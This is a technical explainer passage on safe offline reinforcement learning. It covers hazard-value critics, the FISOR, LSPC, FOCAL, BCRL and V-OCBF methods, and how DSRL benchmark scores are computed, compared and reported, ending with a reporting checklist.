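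*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why a seemingly simpler constraint, requiring a predicted total cost of zero, works badly. Costs are never negative, so the true value of a perfectly safe state is exactly zero, and the smallest overestimate makes the state look unsafe. Hazard values can be well below zero in safe states, so a small overestimate need not make those states look unsafe.

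### The discounted update

An offline learner can't try out policies to find the worst violation ahead, so it trains a critic towards this target:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V_h(s′))

V_h(s′) is the worst violation from the next state onward, assuming the safest recorded actions. The learner estimates it with a low expectile. The maximum takes the worse of the present and the future, whereas an ordinary cost critic adds them. The term (1 − γ) · h(s) pulls the value slightly towards the present score at every step.

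Without discounting, the critic could converge to useless values. Suppose safe states score −1 and violations score 25. With γ at 1, a critic that predicts 25 everywhere would never be corrected, because the target in a safe state is max(−1, 25) = 25. With γ at 0.99, that target is 24.74, and repeated updates lower the value to −1 if no violation lies ahead.

Those two scores are the ones that Zheng and colleagues use in their method, FISOR, and that FOCAL takes over: −1 for any step without cost and 25 for any step with cost. If a violation is certain in n steps and γ is 0.99, the hazard value is

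V_h = −1 + 26 × 0.99ⁿ

| Steps until a certain violation | Hazard value | Reads as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.74 | Infeasible |
| 100 | 8.52 | Infeasible |
| 200 | 2.48 | Infeasible |
| 324 | 0.002 | Infeasible |
| 325 | −0.008 | Feasible |
| 500 | −0.83 | Feasible |

The critic classifies a state as safe when an unavoidable violation is at least 325 steps away. For example, if a car can enter a one-way tunnel that ends in an unavoidable collision 400 steps later, entering has a hazard value of about −0.53, so a policy that selects feasible actions by reward may enter. The value turns positive only when the collision is 324 steps away, and by then the car cannot turn back.

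This matters little in tasks that last 200 steps, but DSRL's speed-limit tasks run for up to 1,000. How much it matters also depends on how quickly the system can recover. At ten decisions a second, 325 steps is over half a minute, long enough for almost any car to stop. With a loaded ship or an industrial furnace, a violation may become unavoidable much earlier. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the crossover to 3,257 steps, while raising the violation score from 25 to 250 moves it only to 550. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that very high values of γ blurred the difference between safe and dangerous states.

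Chance causes a different error, because the critic learns an average over the next states in the log. At the blind junction where one fast pass in fifty ends in a collision, the average is about 0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.48, so the critic classes the fast pass as feasible. With this coding, a single risk must exceed about 4% before the hazard value turns positive. "Safety in every state" therefore holds strictly only where outcomes are predictable.

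The coding also ignores severity, because a scrape and a head-on crash both score 25. In a state that already breaks the rule, the target is 25 for every action, because that is the highest possible score. If a car is already speeding, braking therefore has the same hazard value as accelerating. A critic for total cost would assign braking a lower value because it ends the violation sooner. A graded score, such as the speed over the limit, would at least penalise further acceleration.

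### FISOR: reward inside the region, escape outside it

FISOR trains the policy to maximize reward in feasible states, using only actions that keep the car in feasible states. In infeasible states, it trains the policy only to reduce future constraint violation as far as possible.

Zheng and colleagues show that the best policy for this objective is a reweighted copy of the behaviour policy. The weight of a recorded action is

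feasible state: exp(α₁ · A_r) if Q_h ≤ 0, otherwise 0

infeasible state: exp(−α₂ · A_h)

A_r is the action's predicted reward minus the state's reward value, A_h is the same difference for hazard, and α₁ and α₂ set how selective the policy is. Suppose that in a feasible state the log contains an overtaking manoeuvre with a hazard value of 3, steady driving with −0.8, and braking with −1. Overtaking gets a weight of zero however much reward it earns. If α₁ is 1, steady driving with a reward advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and braking with a reward advantage of −1 gets 0.37.

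The weights depend on critics that don't involve the new policy, so FISOR can learn the hazard critics, the reward critics and the policy separately. Using a Lagrange multiplier makes their training interdependent.

The policy is a diffusion model, which builds up each action in several steps. This suits logs in which drivers handled the same situation differently. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simple network might average the two and drive into the obstacle, while a diffusion model can reproduce either path. FISOR applies the weights while training this model, so it doesn't need a separate network to guide the sampling.

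### LSPC: a restricted space of safe actions

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also separate safety from reward in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but they measure safety by total future cost rather than by the worst violation. Their method, LSPC, uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns each recorded action into a short code and back, like the autoencoder in CPQ.

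1. Cost and reward critics learn from the recorded actions.
2. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the recorded actions, with more weight on those that have a low predicted cost. Codes near zero, the most common ones, then tend to produce low-cost actions.
3. Sampling only codes near zero gives a cautious policy, LSPC-S.
4. A further network learns which code earns the most reward in each state. A squashing function keeps its output between −ε and ε, so it can choose only among the codes near zero. This gives the policy LSPC-O.

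The engineer sets the degree of caution with ε. Koirala and colleagues argue that FISOR lacks this control, and call its policies excessively conservative. On the nine MetaDrive tasks, FISOR averaged a normalised reward of 0.36 and a cost of 0.08, while LSPC-O averaged 0.72 and 0.29.

Low-cost codes are not always safe, though. On the speed-limit task with the two-legged Walker2d robot, the cautious LSPC-S exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.28, while LSPC-O had a cost of 0.02 and more reward. LSPC also comes with a bound on how far its cost can exceed the limit:

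2C / (1 − γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

C is the highest cost of one step, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far the safe policy is from the trained policy and from the best one. With C at 1, γ at 0.99, and both distances at only 0.0001, the bound is about 283, which is too high to show whether a policy meets a cost limit of 10.

### FOCAL: one critic per transition

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, combines FISOR's hazard critics with an autoencoder like LSPC's. FISOR and LSPC both train their policies with exponential weights, which magnify errors in the critics. If the errors in an advantage are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the temperature that scales the advantage, doubling the errors multiplies the variance of the weight by more than 600. Capping the weights limits this, but actions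 at the cap then all get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

FOCAL instead follows the slope of a critic directly. For each recorded step, the hazard critics determine what the policy learns:

| State | Recorded action | What the policy minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Feasible | Distance from the recorded action − λ_r · predicted reward |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | Distance from the recorded action + λ_h · predicted hazard |
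| Feasible | Infeasible | Nothing; FOCAL skips the step |
| Infeasible | Feasible | Nothing; the two critics contradict each other |

No step combines reward and hazard, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how to weigh one against the other. λ_r and λ_h still control how far the policy may move from the logged data. The paper's bound on this movement shows that a larger λ_r can push the training target for a feasible action over the feasibility boundary. The variance bound for this kind of update grows only fourfold when the critic's errors double.

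When choosing an action, FOCAL generates candidates from random codes and adjusts the spread of the codes to the state. The spread is 1 where the hazard value is −1 or lower, 0.6 where it is −0.6, and never less than 0.1. Near danger, the codes therefore stay close to zero and produce more typical actions. FOCAL generates 16 candidates, drops those with a positive hazard value, and takes the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard value.

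An ablation compared this adaptive spread with fixed ones. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost:

| Spread | Ant-like robot under a speed limit | Car reaching goals | Car running | Drone running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.76, 0.00 | 0.62, 1.63 | 0.82, 0.00 | 0.56, 0.80 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.77, 0.00 | 0.62, 1.36 | 0.82, 0.00 | 0.56, 1.26 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.74, 0.00 | 0.59, 1.43 | 0.75, 0.00 | 0.58, 1.33 |
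| Adaptive | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.58, 0.58 |

The adaptive spread did best or nearly best throughout, but narrow sampling is not safer in itself. On the drone task, cost rose as the fixed spread shrank. The reason the adaptive spread works is also less clear than the design suggests, because it may respond to uncertainty more than to distance from danger. In 39% of the states the drone visited, the hazard value was between −1 and −0.1. A certain violation within the 200-step episodes would give at least 2.48, so these intermediate values probably reflect chance, a mixture of good and bad recorded actions, or errors in the critic.

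Filtering candidates helped most on the hopping robot's speed-limit task, where going from one candidate to 16 raised reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered cost from 0.40 to zero. On Walker2d, using 64 candidates lowered cost from 0.50 to 0.31 but also lowered reward from 0.75 to 0.69. Replacing FOCAL's objective with capped exponential weights made cost fluctuate more during training and exceed the limit at several points on both tasks where the researchers tried it. Skipping the contradictory steps made little difference on the one task tested, because they made up less than 5% of the data.

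The researchers also retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost. It stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for the ant-like robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopping robot. The episodes they kept still contained violations, with an average cost of 10 to 19, so this test is weak evidence of how FOCAL would perform when trained on a log without violations.

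FOCAL is much faster than FISOR because it produces its candidates in a single pass. On Walker2d, 1,000 steps took FOCAL 1.43 seconds and FISOR about 18 seconds, including simulator time, or roughly 1.4 and 18 milliseconds per step. Both are fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second, but FISOR would be too slow for one that acts a hundred times a second, even on the fast hardware used here.

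FOCAL met the cost limit of 5 or 10 per episode on all 26 DSRL tasks in the comparison, with the same settings throughout, but its cost was zero on only ten of them. On the MetaDrive tasks, its average cost per episode was 1.6 to 4.7, although training aims for no violations. The critics do not detect all of the danger. On three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had classed the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Some of those actions may have been safe until the policy made a later mistake, but the paper says that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

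### Reachability with a cost budget

FISOR and FOCAL can't use a limit of 10 because their boundary allows no cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends the idea to positive limits by adding the remaining budget to the state. Its method, BCRL, first learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. With a budget of δ, BCRL allows an action if Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. CAPS applies a similar test to choose between policies, but BCRL trains one policy that takes the budget as an input.

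If outcomes are predictable, the new budget is simply what remains after each cost, adjusted for discounting. Chance makes this harder. Suppose the budget is 3, and crossing a junction leads to a state with no unavoidable cost four times in five, and otherwise to one where the car can't avoid a further cost of 10. The expected cost is 2, so crossing is allowed. After bad luck, the car would have a budget of 3 and a minimum cost of 10, and no action would pass. BCRL therefore updates the budget as follows:

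new budget = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

V_C(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. Ignoring the discount, the new budget is 1 after good luck and 11 after bad luck, which averages 3. Some action is always allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected discounted cost stays within the limit if the critics are exact, the policy takes only allowed actions, and the limit is achievable. But because the budget grows after bad luck, single episodes can exceed the limit. BCRL can use a positive limit, but it goes back to constraining the average cost.

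BCRL pairs each recorded step with a random budget large enough to allow its action, so it can train on every step in the log. An ordinary offline algorithm then maximises reward on this data. Nothing blocks a disallowed action at run time. Brahmanage and Kumar instead rely on the policy staying close to the training data, and found that they needed no extra penalty.

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, and training took minutes, while the other methods needed two to three hours. But costs varied widely around these averages. On one button-pressing task, normalised cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10.

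Brahmanage and Kumar also used about two years of recorded ship movements from the Singapore Strait, a rare case of real-world data in this field. The policy steers one ship in a simulator while the surrounding ships repeat their recorded paths. Coming within 555 metres of another ship has a cost of 1. The test used the most congested fifth of the scenarios:

| Controller | Rate of close encounters | Trips that reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's path |
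|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

The policies with the fewest close encounters mostly failed to complete the trip. CCAC's ship averaged 21 metres per second, nearly five times the captains' speed, so its low rate of close encounters is weak evidence that it is safe. BCRL is the most useful compromise, but its improvement of four percentage points is only slightly more than the variation between runs, and 12% of its trips failed. The other ships also can't react, whereas a real captain might slow down or turn away.

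### Learning a safety filter from a log

A hazard critic can also supervise an existing policy. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a control barrier function, B, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The training target is the discounted update above with the signs reversed:

B(s) ← (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min(ℓ(s), B(s′))

Here ℓ is negative where the state breaks the rule. At every step, a filter finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

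rate of change of B + κ(B) ≥ 0

Here κ is an increasing function chosen by the engineer, not the cost limit. If κ(B) = B, then B may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. The car can approach the boundary but has to slow its approach as it gets closer. The filter changes the proposed action only as much as necessary, whereas the switches described earlier hand over to a fallback policy.

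To predict how an action will change B, the filter uses a model of the system's motion learned from the same log. Tayal and colleagues keep this model out of the barrier's training, where it would have to predict the results of unrecorded actions. They tested that choice with a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle:

| Controller | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation without a filter | 48.9% |
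| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Filter, with the learned model also used to train the barrier | 94.6% |
| Filter, with the learned model only at run time | 98.3% |
| Filter, with the true equations of motion at run time | 99.5% |

A plain imitation policy with the filter had fewer than half as many unsafe episodes as FISOR and earned slightly more reward. The filter also had the fewest violations on five of DSRL's speed-limit tasks. In theory, a vehicle that starts safe stays safe, but this guarantee requires an exact barrier and exact knowledge of the vehicle's motion. The learned filter is useful but lacks the proof of safety that a verified shield would have.

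### When to rely on a learned boundary

These methods are attractive mainly because they have no penalty weight to tune. Their safety depends on where the critic places the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and learning that boundary requires data from both sides. In the PROCO experiments, FISOR was unsafe on every task when the log contained almost no violations.

A log provides a partial check of the hazard values. If a held-out drive ended without a violation, its states were feasible for at least that long, barring luck, so positive hazard values there are false alarms. States just before a recorded violation should have positive values. For earlier states, the check is ambiguous because a better driver might still have avoided the violation.

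Avoiding every violation also gives up reward when some cost is acceptable. Of the ten drives in the earlier cost-reward plot, only drive A had no cost, and its reward was 5, compared with 38 for the best drive under a limit of 10. That loss may be worthwhile to prevent collisions. Otherwise, a method that allows some cost up to a limit, such as BCRL or CAPS, fits better.

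## Scoring a policy and comparing published results

Most of the figures in the last three sections are DSRL's normalised scores, which researchers get by running the trained policy in a simulator. These scores often aren't comparable between papers, because papers use different cost limits, tasks and ways of choosing settings.

### The two scores

Liu and colleagues measure a policy's average total reward R and average total cost C per episode, and then compute

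normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task, and κ is the cost limit. A normalised cost above 1 means the policy's average cost exceeded the limit.

Suppose the recorded drives for a task earned rewards between 50 and 450, and a new policy averages a reward of 290 and a cost of 12. Its normalised reward is (290 − 50) / (450 − 50) = 0.6. Its normalised cost is 1.2 with a limit of 10, 0.6 with a limit of 20, and 0.3 with a limit of 40.

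When the limit is zero, the formula adds a small number ε to both C and κ to avoid dividing by zero. The score then depends heavily on ε. A cost of 1 gives a score of 11 if ε is 0.1, and 2 if ε is 1, so the raw cost is more informative.

Normalised reward is easy to misread because the episode that set R_max may have broken the cost limit. In the log of ten drives, rewards ranged from 5 to 95, but the best drive within a cost limit of 10 earned 38, a normalised reward of only 0.37. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. The 2023 results range from −1.01 to 1.05.

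R_min and R_max are fixed for each task, so filtering its dataset doesn't change the scale. If someone removed all the drives above 350 and recomputed R_max, the example policy's score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 with no change in its driving.

### The DSRL procedure

The full procedure for one algorithm on one task is as follows:

1. Take three cost limits. Liu and colleagues use 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive.
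2. Train the algorithm at each limit with three random seeds, which makes nine training runs. CDT can use the same policy for all three limits.
3. Run the final policy from each training run for 20 episodes. With three limits and three seeds, this gives 180 episodes.
4. Divide each cost by the limit that applied to it, then average the normalised rewards and costs.
5. Judge safety first. Only policies with an average normalised cost below 1 compete on reward.

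The last step matters because a single combined score would let a reckless policy make up for its violations with reward.

The procedure requires a simulator both to choose the settings and to run the final test. Liu and colleagues first tuned each base algorithm without a cost limit, then tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40, and finally tuned any settings specific to the algorithm. They checked each choice by running the policy in the simulator, because they wanted to measure the best each algorithm could do. A limit of 40 is the loosest of the three used in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, so the settings may work less well under stricter limits.

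### The 2023 results

The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, for the seven algorithms in the original comparison. The last column gives the number of tasks on which the average cost was below the limit.

| Algorithm | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 |
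| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 | 8 |

BC-Safe met the limit on the most tasks. The text of the 2023 preprint describes BC-Safe as staying below the limit on every task, but the preprint's table has seven exceptions. CDT earned more reward in all three simulators but exceeded the limit on 17 tasks.

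On CarButton1, where a simulated car has to press buttons, CPQ had a reward of 0.42 but a cost of 9.66, nearly ten times the limit. It had the opposite problem on MetaDrive, where its cost of 0.05 was well under the limit but its reward was only −0.06. Those MetaDrive figures are averages over the three tasks in the preprint's main table. Over all nine MetaDrive tasks, the reward is the same and the cost is 0.06.

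Scores also depend on how a simulator defines its tasks. Several algorithms exceeded the cost limit on SafetyGymnasium's circling tasks but did better on the nearly identical ones in BulletSafetyGym. For example, BC-Safe's cost was 1.38 and 3.38 on the two SafetyGymnasium versions with a car, and 0.84 on the BulletSafetyGym version. Liu and colleagues suggest that SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps make training harder.

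These results are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what the library's algorithms could do in 2023. They are still useful for checking that OSRL is installed correctly.

### Telling a safe policy from an idle one

CPQ met the limit on 20 tasks, almost as many as CDT. But its normalised reward was 0.04 or less on 14 of those 20, so most of its apparent safety reflects a collapse in reward. Koirala and colleagues call its behaviour on one MetaDrive task "trivially safe".

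Detecting this requires two reference policies. One is BC-Safe, trained on the same data at the same limit. The other is an idle policy, which applies no steering or throttle to a car, or no force to a robot's joints. It needs no training, but it must run in the simulator for the same number of episodes. Its cost is worth recording too, since a car that stands still in traffic may get hit.

A simple way to combine them is to calculate

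useful share = (R − R_idle) / (R_BC-Safe − R_idle)

An idle policy has a useful share of 0%, and BC-Safe has 100%. Suppose that in the earlier example the idle policy earns 60 and BC-Safe earns 200. A policy that earns 74 then has a useful share of 10% and has almost certainly collapsed, while the policy that earns 290 has a useful share of 164%, even though both might have a normalised cost of 0.3. R_min and R_max cancel out of this ratio, so the useful share is the same with raw or normalised rewards.

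The main results tables of Liu and colleagues, Koirala and colleagues and the QPT and FOCAL papers don't include an idle policy, so readers can't calculate the useful share from them. Comparing a policy with BC-Safe is often enough to spot a useless one. On AntVelocity, where an ant-like robot runs under a speed limit, BC-Safe had a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 0.29 in the 2023 results. BEAR-Lag and CPQ both had a reward of −1.01 and a cost of zero, with no variation. Since their scores match, the two algorithms probably ended up with the same useless behaviour, such as falling over at the start.

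The ratio is not informative when BC-Safe earns about as much as an idle policy. This may be the case on CarButton2, a harder button-pressing task. At a limit of 10, BC-Safe's reward is −0.01 in QPT's comparison, and FOCAL's reward is 0.00 in FOCAL's own comparison. These policies all count as safe, but the car may be pressing few buttons. A better measure for such a task is how much of it the policy completes, such as the number of buttons pressed or, in the test with ships in the Singapore Strait, the share of trips completed.

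### The latest results

Hu and colleagues published their comparison in September 2026. It covers all 38 tasks, with a single limit of 10, three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. Selected rows, again with reward first and cost second:

| Algorithm | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0.42, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.84 | 38 |
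| BC-Safe | 0.36, 0.74 | 0.58, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.13 | 37 |
| FISOR | 0.31, 2.01 | 0.42, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.20 | 33 |
| CAPS | 0.28, 1.27 | 0.51, 0.72 | 0.20, 0.10 | 25 |
| CDT | 0.51, 2.73 | 0.61, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.57 | 23 |

QPT earned more than BC-Safe on 33 tasks and less on five, with its clearest advantage in MetaDrive.

The other recent comparison is in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, the paper that introduced FOCAL. It covers 26 tasks, with a limit of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere:

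| Algorithm | SafetyGymnasium (9 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 | 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 | 15 |
| CDT | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 | 10 |

FOCAL has a clear advantage over FISOR in the first two simulators. On MetaDrive, their rewards are about the same, but FISOR's cost is roughly a third of FOCAL's, so FISOR looks like the better choice for driving, although it makes decisions more slowly.

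The FOCAL comparison has no BC-Safe row, which makes reward collapse harder to detect. QPT's table is a rough substitute for SafetyGymnasium tasks, where both papers use a limit of 10. On SwimmerVelocity, where a swimming robot must stay under a speed limit, QPT's table gives BC-Safe a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.89. FOCAL has a reward of 0.13 and a cost of zero, and FISOR has a reward of −0.04 and a cost of zero. All three are within the limit, but FOCAL and FISOR miss most of the reward that BC-Safe gets by simple imitation.

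QPT and FOCAL meet the limit on every task in their own tests, and BCRL meets it on all 38 of its tasks. Counting safe tasks therefore no longer separates the best methods. Reward, performance at stricter limits, and variation between training runs are now more informative.

### What an average leaves out

A DSRL score is an average over limits, training runs and episodes. Suppose a policy has costs of 18, 12 and 12 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.9, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeded the strictest limit by 80%. A policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 17 would also pass, with an average normalised cost of 0.99.

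Averaging over limits also distorts the standard deviation. The journal version of the 2023 results gives standard deviations over all 180 episodes. Suppose that every episode costs 100 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The normalised costs are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, with a mean of 2.92 and a standard deviation of 1.56, or 53% of the mean, although the cost itself never varied. COptiDICE's costs have almost exactly this ratio on all four SafetyGymnasium circling tasks, which suggests that changing the limit barely affected its cost there. On PointCircle1, for example, the mean is 5.51 and the standard deviation is 2.93.

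The choice of tasks can also change whether a method looks safe. BC-Safe's average cost on MetaDrive is 1.2 over the three tasks in the preprint's main table, but 0.58 over all nine. One task, *hardsparse*, has a cost of 3.25 and counts for a third of the first average but only a ninth of the second. In QPT's table, FISOR's average cost of 2.01 on SafetyGymnasium makes it look unsafe in general, but it met the limit on 16 of the 21 tasks, and the other five account for more than four fifths of the total cost.

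An average over episodes can hide rare disasters. If 19 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 150, the average is 7.5, which meets a limit of 10.

The average is also unreliable in this case. If the true chance of such an episode is one in twenty, another 20 episodes would contain none 36% of the time, for a measured cost of 0, and two or more 26% of the time, for a measured cost of at least 15. The same policy could therefore look perfect, acceptable or unsafe by chance.

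A record without any violations has similar limits. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

| Episodes without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of episodes, the rate is close to 3/n. QPT and FOCAL each have 60 test episodes per task, so even if none had a violation, the true violation rate could still be about one episode in twenty.

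Sixty episodes from three training runs provide less evidence than this, because an engineer deploys a single policy and each policy ran for only 20 episodes. Those 20 episodes can't rule out a rate of almost 14%. Training again also might not produce another safe policy. By the same formula, three safe runs out of three can't rule out that 63% of runs would be unsafe.

Scores just under 1 need similar care. In the 2023 results, BC-Safe had a cost of 0.96 on AntCircle, with a standard deviation of 2.67 over 180 episodes. Even if all the episodes were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 2.67 / √180 ≈ 0.2, so the true average could easily be above the limit.

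### Why the same method gets different scores

CDT's cost on CarButton1 is 1.6 in the 2023 results, 7.05 in the FOCAL paper and 4.91 in QPT's. Much of this difference comes from the limits. If a policy has the same total cost C at limits of 20, 40 and 80, its average normalised cost is

(C/20 + C/40 + C/80) / 3 ≈ 0.029 · C

A score of 1.6 then corresponds to a total cost of about 55:

| Comparison | Limits | Normalised cost | Total cost |
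|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 results | 20, 40, 80 | 1.60 | About 55, if equal at all three limits |
| QPT paper | 10 | 4.91 | 49 |
| FOCAL paper | 10 | 7.05 | 71 |

The normalised scores differ by a factor of more than four, but the total costs differ by a factor of less than 1.5. The conversion is only approximate for CDT, because CDT takes the cost limit as an input and may behave more cautiously when the limit is strict. The reward requested from CDT can also differ between papers. Koirala and colleagues point out that choosing what to request is not trivial and makes CDT's results harder to interpret.

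The conversion is more reliable for methods that ignore the limit, such as imitation of the whole dataset, because their total cost should not depend on it. On AntVelocity, imitation's 2023 score of 3.72 converts to 12.8 at a limit of 10, and the FOCAL paper reports 12.2. But on HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, its score of 13.1 converts to 44.9, while the FOCAL paper reports 17.9. Something other than the limit must have changed, such as the training settings, the software or random variation across three runs.

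LSPC is another example, because its training doesn't use the limit. In the paper by Koirala and colleagues, LSPC-O has an average cost of 0.29 on MetaDrive, which converts to about 1.0 at a limit of 5, not far from the 1.22 in the FOCAL paper. On CarButton1, however, LSPC-O's cost of 0.11 converts to 0.38 at a limit of 10, while the FOCAL paper reports 3.36. The FOCAL paper used LSPC's official code and published settings, so an engineer can't tell from the two papers which result to expect.

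FISOR is within the cost limit on all 26 tasks in the FOCAL paper but exceeds it on five tasks in QPT's table, because QPT's table includes tasks that the FOCAL paper leaves out. The five are PointGoal1 and the four circling tasks in SafetyGymnasium, including PointCircle1, where FISOR's cost is 12.8. FISOR is within the limit in both papers on the 26 tasks they share, so the measurements don't contradict each other.

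### Checking where the baseline figures come from

On all four button-pressing tasks, QPT's reward and cost entries for the baselines BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE match the 2023 results to the last printed digit. For example, CPQ on CarButton1 has a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 9.66 in both. The 2023 figures are averages over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, but Hu and colleagues describe a limit of 10 for every task and say that they ran the baselines themselves. The figures alone are not enough to determine why they match.

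If the entries in those rows are the 2023 averages, they understate the baselines' costs at a limit of 10. BCQ-Lag's 1.63 on CarButton1 would convert to about 5.6, and the FOCAL paper reports 6.68. The mismatch would then favor the baselines rather than QPT. In the same table, BCQ-Lag also has the same pair of scores, 0.53 and 8.35, on PointCircle2 and CarCircle2, which would be a surprising coincidence because the tasks use different robots.

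Some standard deviations in the FOCAL paper also match those in the 2024 journal version of the DSRL results. On CarButton1, both report cost standard deviations of 0.12 for CDT, 0.59 for BCQ-Lag, 5.71 for CPQ and 1.29 for COptiDICE, although the means differ. The FOCAL paper describes the standard deviations as variation across three training runs, while the journal version describes them as variation over 180 episodes. Until someone clarifies this, it is safer not to use these baseline standard deviations to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

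QPT's and FOCAL's tables also agree exactly on CarGoal1 and CarGoal2 for BCQ-Lag, CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR. Two independent experiments are very unlikely to produce the same eight pairs of means, so these results shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

Reusing published figures is reasonable when the procedure is the same, because retraining every baseline takes a lot of compute. The paper by Koirala and colleagues also follows the procedure with three limits, and nearly all its BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ figures equal those from 2023. Readers only need to know which figures are new and which limits apply to the old ones.

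### Choosing the configuration

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the weight on predicted cost. Hu and colleagues choose them by test score. They report the configuration with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none meets the limit. They give this rule when describing the baselines, so it probably applies to every method in the table.

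The choice of weight can matter a lot. On HopperVelocity, QPT's reward rose as the weight on predicted reward increased to 1, then fell sharply at 2. The published score is what QPT can achieve when someone can choose the weight after seeing such curves.

Choosing a configuration by its test score also makes the reported cost lower than the true cost. Suppose ten configurations all break the limit of 1, each with a true normalised cost of 1.05, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each configuration has a 31% chance of measuring below 1, so the chance that at least one passes is over 97%, and the table would then list the method as safe.

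QPT's cost is 0.90 or higher on 13 of the 38 tasks, and 0.99 on two of them, which leaves little room for such an error. A rule that favours high reward among configurations below the limit tends to select costs close to it, so this doesn't mean the method is unsafe. But the cost on some of those tasks could well be above 1 in a repeat test with new seeds.

FOCAL uses the same settings for all 26 tasks, which leaves less room for picking lucky results. Simulator results still influenced at least one setting, the 16 candidate actions per step, which was chosen after testing four values on five tasks that also appear in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings in the simulator too, but they reported the policy from the end of training. Reporting the best-scoring policy from any point in training would have added another round of selection.

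For a fairer test, a researcher can tune the settings on a few tasks, fix them, then train with new seeds on the remaining tasks and report all the results. The researcher can also report the result of a default configuration and the range of results over all the configurations tried, to show what someone with only logged data could expect.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a trained policy should let a reader answer the following questions:

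1. Which tasks, dataset version and filters did the researchers use, and why did they leave out any tasks?
2. What were the cost limits, and what were the reward and cost at each limit separately?
3. What were the raw total reward and cost, and which R_min and R_max set the scale?
4. How did BC-Safe and an idle policy do at the same limit? If the task has a goal, how often did the policy reach it?
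5. How many training runs were there, how many episodes did each policy run for, and what was the result of each run?
6. Does each standard deviation describe variation between episodes, training runs or limits?
7. What share of episodes exceeded the limit, and what was the cost of the worst one?
8. If there were no violations, what is the highest violation rate that the number of episodes can't rule out?
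9. Which baseline results are new, which come from earlier papers, and did the earlier papers use the same limits?
10. How many configurations did the researchers try, did they use the simulator to choose among them, and did they test the chosen one again with new seeds?

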